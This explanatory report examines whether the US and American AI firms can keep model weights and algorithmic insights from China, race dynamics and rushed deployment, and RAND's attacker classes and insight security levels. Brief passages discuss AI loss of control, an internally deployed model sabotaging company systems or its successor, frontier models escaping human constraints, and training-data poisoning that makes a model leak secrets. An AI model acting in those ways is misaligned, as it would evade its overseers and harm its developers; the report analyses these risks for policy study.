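# Can states keep AI secrets, and does the US-China race make a rushed deployment more likely?

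## What is being protected, who is competing, and what could go wrong

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and many people in government and in AI companies say the two countries are in a race. American developers have technical knowledge that their Chinese rivals would like to have, and it is unclear whether a company, or even a state, can keep it secret. Developers who fear that a rival will overtake them may also deploy powerful systems before checking them properly. How well a country keeps its secrets may affect how far ahead it stays, which may in turn affect how much time its developers spend on safety.

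### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. "General" means that the same model can write software, draft a contract and work through a physics problem. Building a frontier model takes compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and the word also covers the chips that supply it. Data is the text, code, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working system.

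Developers first choose a design, today usually a variant of the transformer. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, lets a model relate the parts of a text to one another. The model contains an enormous number of adjustable values, called model weights, which start out random. In training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of chips repeat this step for weeks or months. In post-training, developers then adjust the weights further, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that human judges prefer.

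Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in October 2026, has 3 trillion of them, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Anyone who copies such a file and has the chips to load it can run the model. Moonshot gives its files away, a practice called "open weights". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on servers they control and sell access, so customers can send questions and receive answers without getting a copy of the weights.

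An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts insights by the stage at which developers use them. Some are used in training, such as the transformer or a new way of cleaning data at scale. Others are used in post-training. A third group is used in running a finished model, such as storing the weights in a coarser form to save memory or having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The definition excludes weights and raw data. It also excludes public knowledge, unless a company has built it into something proprietary. An insight can be as small as a trick that someone could explain in a few sentences of conversation or as large as a training system with tens of thousands of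 lines of code.

The reason insights matter so much is that they multiply compute. Researchers use the term effective compute for the product of the two:

effective compute = compute × efficiency of the algorithms

An insight that halves the computation needed for a given result lets a developer with 100,000 chips do what previously took 200,000, but it doesn't help a developer with no chips. A recent example of such an insight comes from Z.AI, another Chinese company, which released a model with 750 billion weights in November 2026. The company credits a new design with bringing the model level with ones of two to three trillion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

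### Stolen weights and stolen insights

A thief who takes a model's weight file can run the model the same day and adapt it to his purposes without doing his own research. But companies release new models every few months, so the stolen one will not stay the best for long.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of stolen insights with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method of rewarding preferred answers, which researchers described publicly in 2017. A rival who had obtained it before then would not have gained a usable model, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. For this reason, the RAND researchers judge some insights to be more strategically valuable than any single model.

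They say that judgement holds only if the thief has enough compute, data and engineering talent to use what he has taken. A thief who lacks these might sell the insight to someone better equipped, or use it to close one gap, but he could not build a frontier model with it. China has the engineers and several companies that already build strong models, but it is short of advanced chips, which US export rules restrict. An insight that saves compute is therefore more valuable to a Chinese developer than to almost anyone else, and it becomes more valuable each time the US tightens those rules.

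It is hard to establish how far better algorithms can replace chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, but that excludes earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts have estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. US security agencies also say that DeepSeek drew much of its training data from American models. The case shows that algorithms can make up for some missing hardware, but less than the $5.6 million figure suggests.

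The line between weights and insights is also somewhat blurred in practice, because a weight file can reveal some of the methods used to make it. A developer can also copy a model's abilities without its weights or methods through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires only the answers that a paying customer gets.

### The companies and the security agencies

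Private companies do nearly all of the frontier work on both sides. These are the developers that matter most for the contest.

| Country | Developer | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | GPT |
| United States | Anthropic | Claude |
| United States | Google | Gemini |
| United States | xAI | Grok |
| United States | Meta | Muse |
| China | DeepSeek | V and R series |
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi |
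| China | Alibaba | Qwen |
| China | Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) | GLM |
| China | MiniMax | M series |
| China | StepFun | Step |
| China | Xiaomi | MiMo |

The Chinese developers are companies rather than government laboratories. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.AI, for example, in Beijing in 2019, and it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models from both countries, investors valued Z.AI at $65 billion by July, on revenue of $105 million the year before. A company in that position has commercial reasons to hurry, whatever Beijing wants from it. So do its American counterparts, which compete with one another at least as directly as with Chinese companies.

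The main American agencies that deal with theft are the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend sensitive networks, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and civilian agencies defend theirs, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which investigates espionage at home. The Commerce Department controls chip exports. China's principal intelligence service is the Ministry of State Security, which combines spying abroad with counter-espionage at home, and the armed forces have their own cyber units. Both states therefore have services that steal secrets and services that guard them. Because American companies have the most advanced AI, most of the concern is about China stealing from them.

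Public statements about the Chinese state's own role differ in strength. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the first six Chinese developers in the table of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed the campaigns, and the agencies are themselves a party to the contest. Yusuf Mahmood went further in written testimony to a House of Representatives committee in April 2026, saying that state-backed operatives, as well as companies, were using increasingly aggressive methods to steal American AI. There is little doubt that Chinese hackers can reach well-defended targets. In August 2026 the NSA (2026), together with the FBI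 and a US military cyber unit, warned of a China-linked group that goes after military systems and critical infrastructure.

### Where the two countries stand in December 2026

The United States leads in the most capable models and in advanced chips, while China's strengths are energy, cheap models and the spread of AI through its economy (JPMorganChase, *Beyond the Benchmarks*, 2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is among the strongest open-weight models, but it trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a widely used index of test results (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). In September, an academic specialist interviewed by the Associated Press called the gap "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026).

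The gap may since have stopped narrowing. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, and since 19 November a US rule has required licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power altogether.

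A lead here means the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Published figures often measure something else. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance difference of around 3 percent, which nobody can convert into months without knowing how hard the last 3 percent is. CAISI estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 model was about eight months behind the frontier, but such an estimate measures how long ago American models had the same ability. It equals the lead only if the follower will cover the remaining ground as fast as the leader did, and a follower that has just lost much of its compute probably will not.

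### Accidents, misuse and rushed deployment

An AI accident is harm from an AI system that no person intended. Misuse is harm that somebody did intend, with the system as the tool. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, draw much the same line. In IISD's summary of their work, malicious use covers such things as crime, cyberattacks and biological weapons risks, while "malfunctions" covers unreliable behaviour and the possible loss of control of a system. (Effects on jobs and on human autonomy make up a further category, which has little to do with secrets.)

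Most malfunctions are ordinary, such as flawed code or misleading medical advice that a user trusts without checking. The extreme case is loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and getting it back is hard or impossible. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes this as a hypothesised risk. Loss of control counts as an accident even if the system is, in some sense, pursuing its own aim, because no person intended the result.

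The same ability can lead to misuse or accidents. Anthropic's Mythos model finds software weaknesses that human experts had missed. It would be misuse if a criminal gang used a stolen copy to break into banks, and an accident if a bank had such a model repair its software and the model brought down the payment system. Theft of weights or insights most directly affects the risk of misuse, because it changes who has such models, while a race most directly affects the risk of accidents, because it may influence how well developers understand their models before relying on them.

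A race would do this damage through rushed deployment, which means putting a system to use before the checks that its makers would have made without competition. That comparison with a world without competition makes rushed deployment difficult to prove. Speed alone is not evidence of it, since a company may release a model quickly because the checks went well. A company may also delay a release for reasons unrelated to safety. Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 and missed the date. According to The Business Times, the causes included better American safeguards against distillation, and the new computing rule could push the launch into 2027. That account does not suggest that anyone at Z.AI wanted more time for safety tests.

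Using a model inside the company that built it also counts as deployment. A model's first users are often its own developers, who may let it write code, run experiments or help train its successor months before any customer sees it. A model with that kind of access could damage the company's systems or slip errors into the next model before the public knows it exists. Outsiders who watch only release dates would miss a rushed internal deployment.

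### How secrets might affect safety

The argument that espionage affects the risk of accidents has three steps. Whether a country keeps its secrets affects how far ahead it is, the size of its lead affects the pressure its developers feel, and that pressure affects how much care they take. Care includes testing for dangerous abilities, watching how a system behaves in use, and being willing to hold it back. Someone who accepts all three steps may conclude that better security would make AI safer, because a country that is comfortably ahead can wait.

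Each link can fail. A lead depends on chips and money as well as on secrets, and a rival may discover an insight independently, after which guarding it achieves nothing. The second link depends on what people believe about the lead, and they can be badly wrong. JPMorganChase notes that neither governments nor companies have much incentive to disclose their progress or their constraints. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 revealed a far smaller gap than many had assumed. A large lead over China would also not relieve the pressure that OpenAI and Anthropic put on each other.

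The last link assumes a safety-speed trade-off, meaning that care slows a developer down. Where that holds, a lead gives the leader time, but the leader still has to choose whether to use it for testing or for getting further ahead. The whole argument also assumes that the two states are racing toward the same goal. There is at least some reason to doubt this, because JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on wide adoption.

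## Why many expect state competition to shape AI, and why others doubt it

Much of the belief in a US-China race comes from an argument about military and political power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, and Anthropic restated it in May 2026. Both are writing about AI more powerful than any that companies sell today. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts.

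### The argument

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay in the series that deals with China, Aschenbrenner reasons roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence will give its owner decisive military and economic power.
2. Governments will notice as AI's abilities and revenues grow.
3. China can compete once its leaders decide to.
4. Governments will therefore take a direct part in building AI.
5. It matters enormously which country gets there first, and by how much.

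The last step in Aschenbrenner's argument is that a dictator with this technology might stay in power indefinitely. Past dictatorships ended because soldiers mutinied, officials plotted or crowds rebelled. He thinks a ruler with an obedient robot army and AI that could check every citizen for disloyalty would face none of these threats. He also thinks that a lead would give more time for safety work, and he wants American AI companies to guard their secrets far more tightly.

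Anthropic's *2028* (2026) has the same structure and raises a similar fear, that AI will remove the need for human enforcers that has always limited repression. It describes two versions of the year 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies write the rules for AI. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Beijing has adopted them faster in its economy and armed forces, and the balance of power has shifted in its favor.

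Anthropic would gain commercially from the measures it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors. That is a reason to check its claims against other evidence, though it doesn't make them false.

### Would superintelligence be decisive?

Aschenbrenner's first premise depends on speed. Developers could run billions of copies of an AI scientist, and he expects those copies to do decades of military research in a few years. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war took 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 people while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. In his view, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and a lead of months might be enough if AI were improving itself quickly.

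Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and mass-produced interceptors could shoot down the rest. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, are unconvinced, partly because many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to any network that an AI could attack. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that nuclear security specialists find the idea very hard to accept. Nobody can settle this by experiment, but an attacker would need to be confident of destroying almost every warhead, because a handful of survivors could destroy several cities. A government would have to trust an untried system with that judgement.

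Another objection is that no country keeps a weapon to itself for long. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. But four years is longer than any lead Aschenbrenner calls decisive, which weakens the comparison. It matters more that the United States did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could only "win" for good by conquering its rival, wrecking the rival's research and watching it forever, or threatening it with annihilation. They say politicians who mean this by winning should tell the public. Aschenbrenner imagines a gentler ending, in which a clearly beaten China accepts a deal that leaves its government alone and shares the benefits, though China would still be accepting it because the alternative was worse.

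The strongest argument for expecting a lasting lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Suppose China stays eight months behind throughout. At today's pace, eight months separates two fairly similar models. If AI research sped up tenfold, it would separate models as far apart as today's and those of nearly seven years ago. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues more generally that the race has no finish line and that the gap in capabilities is what matters.

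Arbel and Tokson expect no such explosion. They note that each further improvement in a model has tended to need a multiple of the previous compute, and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow progress. Anthropic expects the loop to strengthen, because companies with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and get more help from their own models. This disagreement about the pace of automated research matters more to the first premise than the history of nuclear weapons does. Su and Jia (2025), two Shanghai scholars, warn against relying on that history at all in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"). They argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in how it works and how it affects security, and that a Cold War picture with two players leaves out everyone else.

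### Is there anything to win?

Arbel and Tokson's larger objection is to the word "race". AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race, and they think a country that speeds up often leads its rivals to speed up too. Their main example is o1, released in September 2024, which was OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

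They acknowledge that some leads have lasted decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill that is hard to acquire, whereas AI methods spread through papers and researchers who change jobs. They see even less to gain from a lead in the commercial market, because customers switch easily between models and many care more about price or reliability than about having the most capable one. They conclude that an American lead is worth having, but not worth exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to drugs or cars.

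Their case is strongest against the claims politicians usually make, about jobs, exports and setting standards. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, because they concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous". They object that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, so whoever builds it first may be the first to lose control of it. That is a good reason not to hurry, but it doesn't show that the advantages would be small.

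Anthropic agrees that the contest is ongoing, with no finish line. It divides the contest into four fronts: the most capable models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. It ranks the first as most important, arguing that better models also win more users.

*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026), written for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues for putting adoption ahead of building the best model. It argues that a country gains little from a superb model that its factories and hospitals do not use, and that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most industrial purposes. The paper cites China's 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and the 260 Chinese hospitals using DeepSeek's models. It also cites a survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they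 trust AI, against 32 percent in the United States. Western countries will not catch up in adoption, the paper argues, unless they make AI safe enough to earn that trust.

Some of this evidence is weak. Port cranes and factory robots mostly do not depend on frontier models, and adoption figures vary widely with how adoption is defined. Klaassen and McDonald say that 40 percent of American and European firms have adopted AI in their work. Zhou (2026) puts the figure for the European Union at 13 percent in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), a Chinese overview of the field.

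The disagreement with Anthropic is also narrower than the title suggests. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by using them better, as in its second scenario. Klaassen and McDonald accept that small differences may be decisive in certain military uses. A model a few months behind will probably run a warehouse as well as the best one, but it may be a poor substitute in cyber operations, where the first side to find a flaw can exploit it or repair it. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month after getting access to its Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing would have been alone in knowing about those flaws for a while.

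### Have governments stepped in, and can China keep up?

The second premise has largely come true in Washington. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recounts that a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

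The fourth premise has held up less well so far. Aschenbrenner predicted some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, but at the end of 2026 private companies still do the work. Trump's first move on AI was to revoke the safety reporting rules that President Biden had imposed on them. But there are signs of closer government involvement. Zhou reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pushed leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5 percent of their shares in a vehicle of the government's choosing, and that the Pentagon has listed Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk". Governments have shaped AI heavily through chip controls, military contracts and data centre permits, but these give them much less control than running a laboratory would.

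Aschenbrenner and Anthropic disagree on the third premise. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought chips would not hold China back for long. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. Over the previous decade China had also built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He expected China to build bigger data centres and steal the algorithms.

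Anthropic thinks the compute gap is widening. It cites an estimate that Huawei's chip production will provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic says China stays close through smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. Moonshot expects a slower release schedule if it loses access to foreign data centres, which fits Anthropic's view better than Aschenbrenner's. Still, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 189 models in a July 2026 comparison that Zhou cites. China seems able to stay close to the frontier, but there is much less evidence that it could overtake the US.

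### How companies promoted the race in Washington

American companies warned politicians about a Chinese threat long before Chinese models were good. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software to the military, used the same threat to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts.

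From 2021 a different group took up the idea, one more interested in AGI than in contracts. A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Officials who believed that AGI might arrive soon, and that the first country to have it would dominate, helped write the export controls of October 2022. One person Transformer names in this connection, Tarun Chhabra, coordinated Biden's technology competition with China and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after his essays appeared. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres, all of which would profit from the build-out he called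 for.

Companies have also used China as an argument against regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan and tied it to every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about this method.

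The argument could still be right, even if some of the people making it stand to profit from it. Some of the officials who wrote the chip controls had worried about AGI for years before it was fashionable. But the idea of a race does not by itself settle which policy to adopt. Anthropic concludes from it that the United States should sell China fewer chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called export controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

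Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded work at two of the research groups that shaped the chip controls, and Transformer's editor helped write the academic paper behind the article.

### What China's leaders and companies want

Thompson often hears people in AI argue that America must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. He found that many who say this immediately admit they know little about China.

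Official Chinese documents mostly treat AI as a tool for the economy. Transformer reports that the national strategy, AI+, is a plan for putting AI into manufacturing, science and other sectors, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does include a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI, but that is cautious wording for a national priority. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's scarce chips in one place, which a serious state project would probably require. Sheehan says China's leaders now care about AI far more than any other technology, but they see it as a way to improve a huge number of industries.

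In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping compared AI to a legendary horse that should run both fast and steadily. *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary on the speech from the state news agency Xinhua, adds that without reins such a horse might turn wild and escape its riders.

The companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, privately told investors in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. Moonshot has the same stated goal. Alibaba had publicly embraced superintelligence by October 2025, according to an NBC News story summarised in CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post surveying Chinese views, jacquesthibs writes that Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He thinks Chinese companies now believe in AGI but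 not yet in superintelligence.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most observers believe, and called himself an outlier for saying so. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that many Chinese researchers expect AGI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. She suspects each country imagines the kind of AI it is best equipped to build, and China has a strong robotics industry but few advanced chips.

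In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay that discussed an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. In the essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during such an explosion AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. It was quite a change of tone from September, when, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing dismissed similar fears from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering" and seemed more worried that people would use AI to disrupt society.

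The warning is easy to overstate, since it is one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan gives as much attention to faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing demands that AI always remain under human control but does not call for slowing its development, and proposes that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and public health. Some readers take the passage as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and others note that the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. However, the editors chose to repeat the warning nearly word for word eleven days later in a shorter web article, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

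The evidence suggests that Chinese companies increasingly want AGI but that the government has not organised the country around it. That could change. A leader who comes to believe in an intelligence explosion has reason to be careful, but also to want to control it first. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that China's leaders would "wake up" to AGI. The essay in *Qiushi* could be an early sign of that, or it could show only that they have begun to take the risk seriously.

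### How believing in a race can start one

International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when one state's defensive step looks aggressive to another. A government builds up its forces because it feels unsafe. Its neighbour can see the forces but not the motive, so it builds up its own. The first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up spending more and feeling less safe, even if neither wanted to attack.

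AI fits this pattern well, because the same model can find vulnerabilities in a country's own defences or in another country's. American officials describe chip controls as protecting a lead. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, says three American administrations in a row have treated China as their main strategic competitor in AI. Qing Yuan complains that "individual countries" have repeatedly imposed export controls that break up global supply chains, and says trust between the major powers keeps falling as a result.

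Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can produce this dilemma where none existed, because each side takes the other's investment as evidence that it is racing. Sacks gave Transformer a small example from a conference in Shanghai, which she was attending when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. Matthews (2026) takes a hawkish view in *China is threatening America in the AI race*, but he too warns Washington against encouraging Beijing to see an existential struggle.

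This explanation has limits. Anthropic points out that Beijing's big programmes to build a chip industry, such as Made in China 2025, began years before the American controls, so they cannot have been a reaction to those controls. The security dilemma also assumes that both states mostly want to be safe. Aschenbrenner doesn't believe this of a government that has interned Uyghurs, crushed dissent in Hong Kong and seeks control of Taiwan. If he is right, reassurance from Washington would not remove the threat. Arbel and Tokson do not really answer him on this point, since they refer throughout to a "peaceful competitor".

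Even so, countries can race for a prize that isn't real, or against a rival that isn't pursuing it. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give anyone decisive power, but he thinks the two countries' developers are in a real prisoner's dilemma, where each has reason to press on because it fears the other will. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that Trump said in September 2026 that people who wanted to slow down were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". An official in Beijing who had given superintelligence little thought might reasonably conclude from such remarks that China should develop it.

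## How algorithmic secrets leak and what it would take to stop a top intelligence service

In a study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine how a thief might obtain an AI company's algorithmic insights and what the company could do about it. The study follows *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which covers the same problem for weight files. In both, the researchers work out what it would take to keep a given secret from a given attacker, but they leave companies to decide which secrets deserve protection.

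### A workshop of 20 experts

The evidence for the 2026 study comes mainly from a workshop in May 2025. Ten specialists met in San Francisco, and ten more contributed separately. Participants filled in worksheets beforehand, judging yes or no whether attackers of different strengths could carry out each kind of attack and whether a defence could blunt it. The researchers converted the answers into scores from 1 to 5 and adjusted their proposed protections to address gaps between the perceived strength of attackers and defences. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and read published accounts of espionage.

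The results are informed opinion, because nobody tried to break into a company that had adopted the measures. A score based on yes-or-no answers reflects how many experts thought an attack feasible rather than how often it would succeed. The researchers refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix doesn't contain them, so outsiders cannot see how divided the experts were about any particular attack.

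The participants were better equipped to judge how a spy works than how much a security rule would slow down a lab. Eight were security engineers or security leaders, three knew hardware security, and three knew human intelligence (collecting secrets from people). Only one is listed under AI research and one under AI safety.

### Why a short idea can be the hardest to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how hard an insight is to protect. The first is its size, since a person can memorise a short idea but not a large software system. The second is how many people need it for their work. This number is often high, because engineers must know a method to build it into a product. The third is where the insight is held. The same training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, and each copy is open to a different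 kind of theft. The fourth is how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. A subtle training trick may leave no trace, but anyone who used OpenAI's o1 could tell that it reasoned at length before answering.

How much a thief gains from a stolen algorithmic insight depends on how widely it applies and how soon others would find it anyway. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute that language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an insight that halves the compute equals about eight months of ordinary progress, and one that saves 10 percent equals about five weeks.

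Bulkier insights are naturally harder to steal, but the researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer is a valuable insight that is easy to pass on. Earlier language models typically read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. The transformer drops the summary and lets each word draw directly on the others, so chips can process a whole passage at once during training. An engineer could explain that to a competitor in less than a minute. Workshop participants said that an idea of this kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

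If Google had kept the transformer secret instead of publishing it, a rival who heard a one-minute summary would still have had to work out the details and run many experiments. But the rival would have known that the approach worked and which experiments to run, which is much of what a research team spends its time and money finding out. A company that guards only its largest files leaves this kind of knowledge exposed.

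### How secrets get out

The 2026 study lists 44 routes of attack in nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing login details, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, human intelligence, unusual access to data or networks, physical intrusion, and attacks through suppliers.

Thirty-eight of the routes come from the earlier study of model weights. The six new ones exist mostly because people can see, hear and talk about an idea, but cannot usefully do so with a file of several trillion numbers. Three of the new routes involve watching or listening, two involve what current and former employees tell others, and one involves tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

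The experts worried most about human sources. Many of these leaks are unintentional. AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences and over dinner, and someone who is free to discuss most of what he knows may misjudge which parts to keep secret. An intelligence officer can encourage such talk without revealing an interest in secrets. Employees who change jobs also take their knowledge with them, and may not realise that some of it belongs to their old employer.

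Several routes were rated feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These work because the defender has been careless, and states can use them too. An intelligence service has no reason to use its most advanced tools on a company it can breach by simpler means, so basic precautions are worth taking even though they would not stop a determined state.

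AI coding assistants are a newer way for secrets to leak. An assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may reveal one team's methods to someone on another team who isn't allowed to see them. Giving both teams the same assistant could therefore undo expensive efforts to keep their work separate.

### From a hobbyist to a state

Both studies use the same scale of attackers, called operational capacity or OC. Each class describes the effort behind a single operation.

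| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
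| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

OC3 includes both insiders and criminal gangs because the two cost about the same to defend against. Insiders have far less money and expertise than a gang, but they already have access.

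The budgets understate what a state can do. An intelligence service can use tools, informants and intercepted communications it has already paid for, so one more operation may cost little extra. RAND makes this point about model weights, and it applies equally to algorithmic insights.

The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so a company needs to know whether it would be one of the few OC5 targets. A maker of office software probably would not be. But anyone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence would decide the balance of power should expect China to make the leading American AI companies its top OC5 targets.

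### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight security level (ISL) for each class of attacker, with the same number as the class. The levels are cumulative, and each assumes that the company already protects its weights to a matching standard.

At ISL1, staff would barely notice the rules. They log in with two-factor authentication, their laptops run software that looks for intruders, and experimental models stay off the public internet. At ISL2, the company also controls phones and laptops, limits browser extensions to an approved list, follows proper exit procedures for departing staff, and normally shares sensitive results only with teams that need them. The researchers think many AI developers already do most of this.

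ISL3 roughly matches the security practices of a careful defence contractor. Staff cannot use their own devices for research or plug in USB drives, and they must lock away their notes when they leave their desks. Sensitive projects have code names and lists of authorised people. Software looks for unusual behaviour, such as an employee suddenly opening many files, and the company screens recruits and carries out spot checks. Researchers would find some of this irritating, but the workplace would still feel like a technology company.

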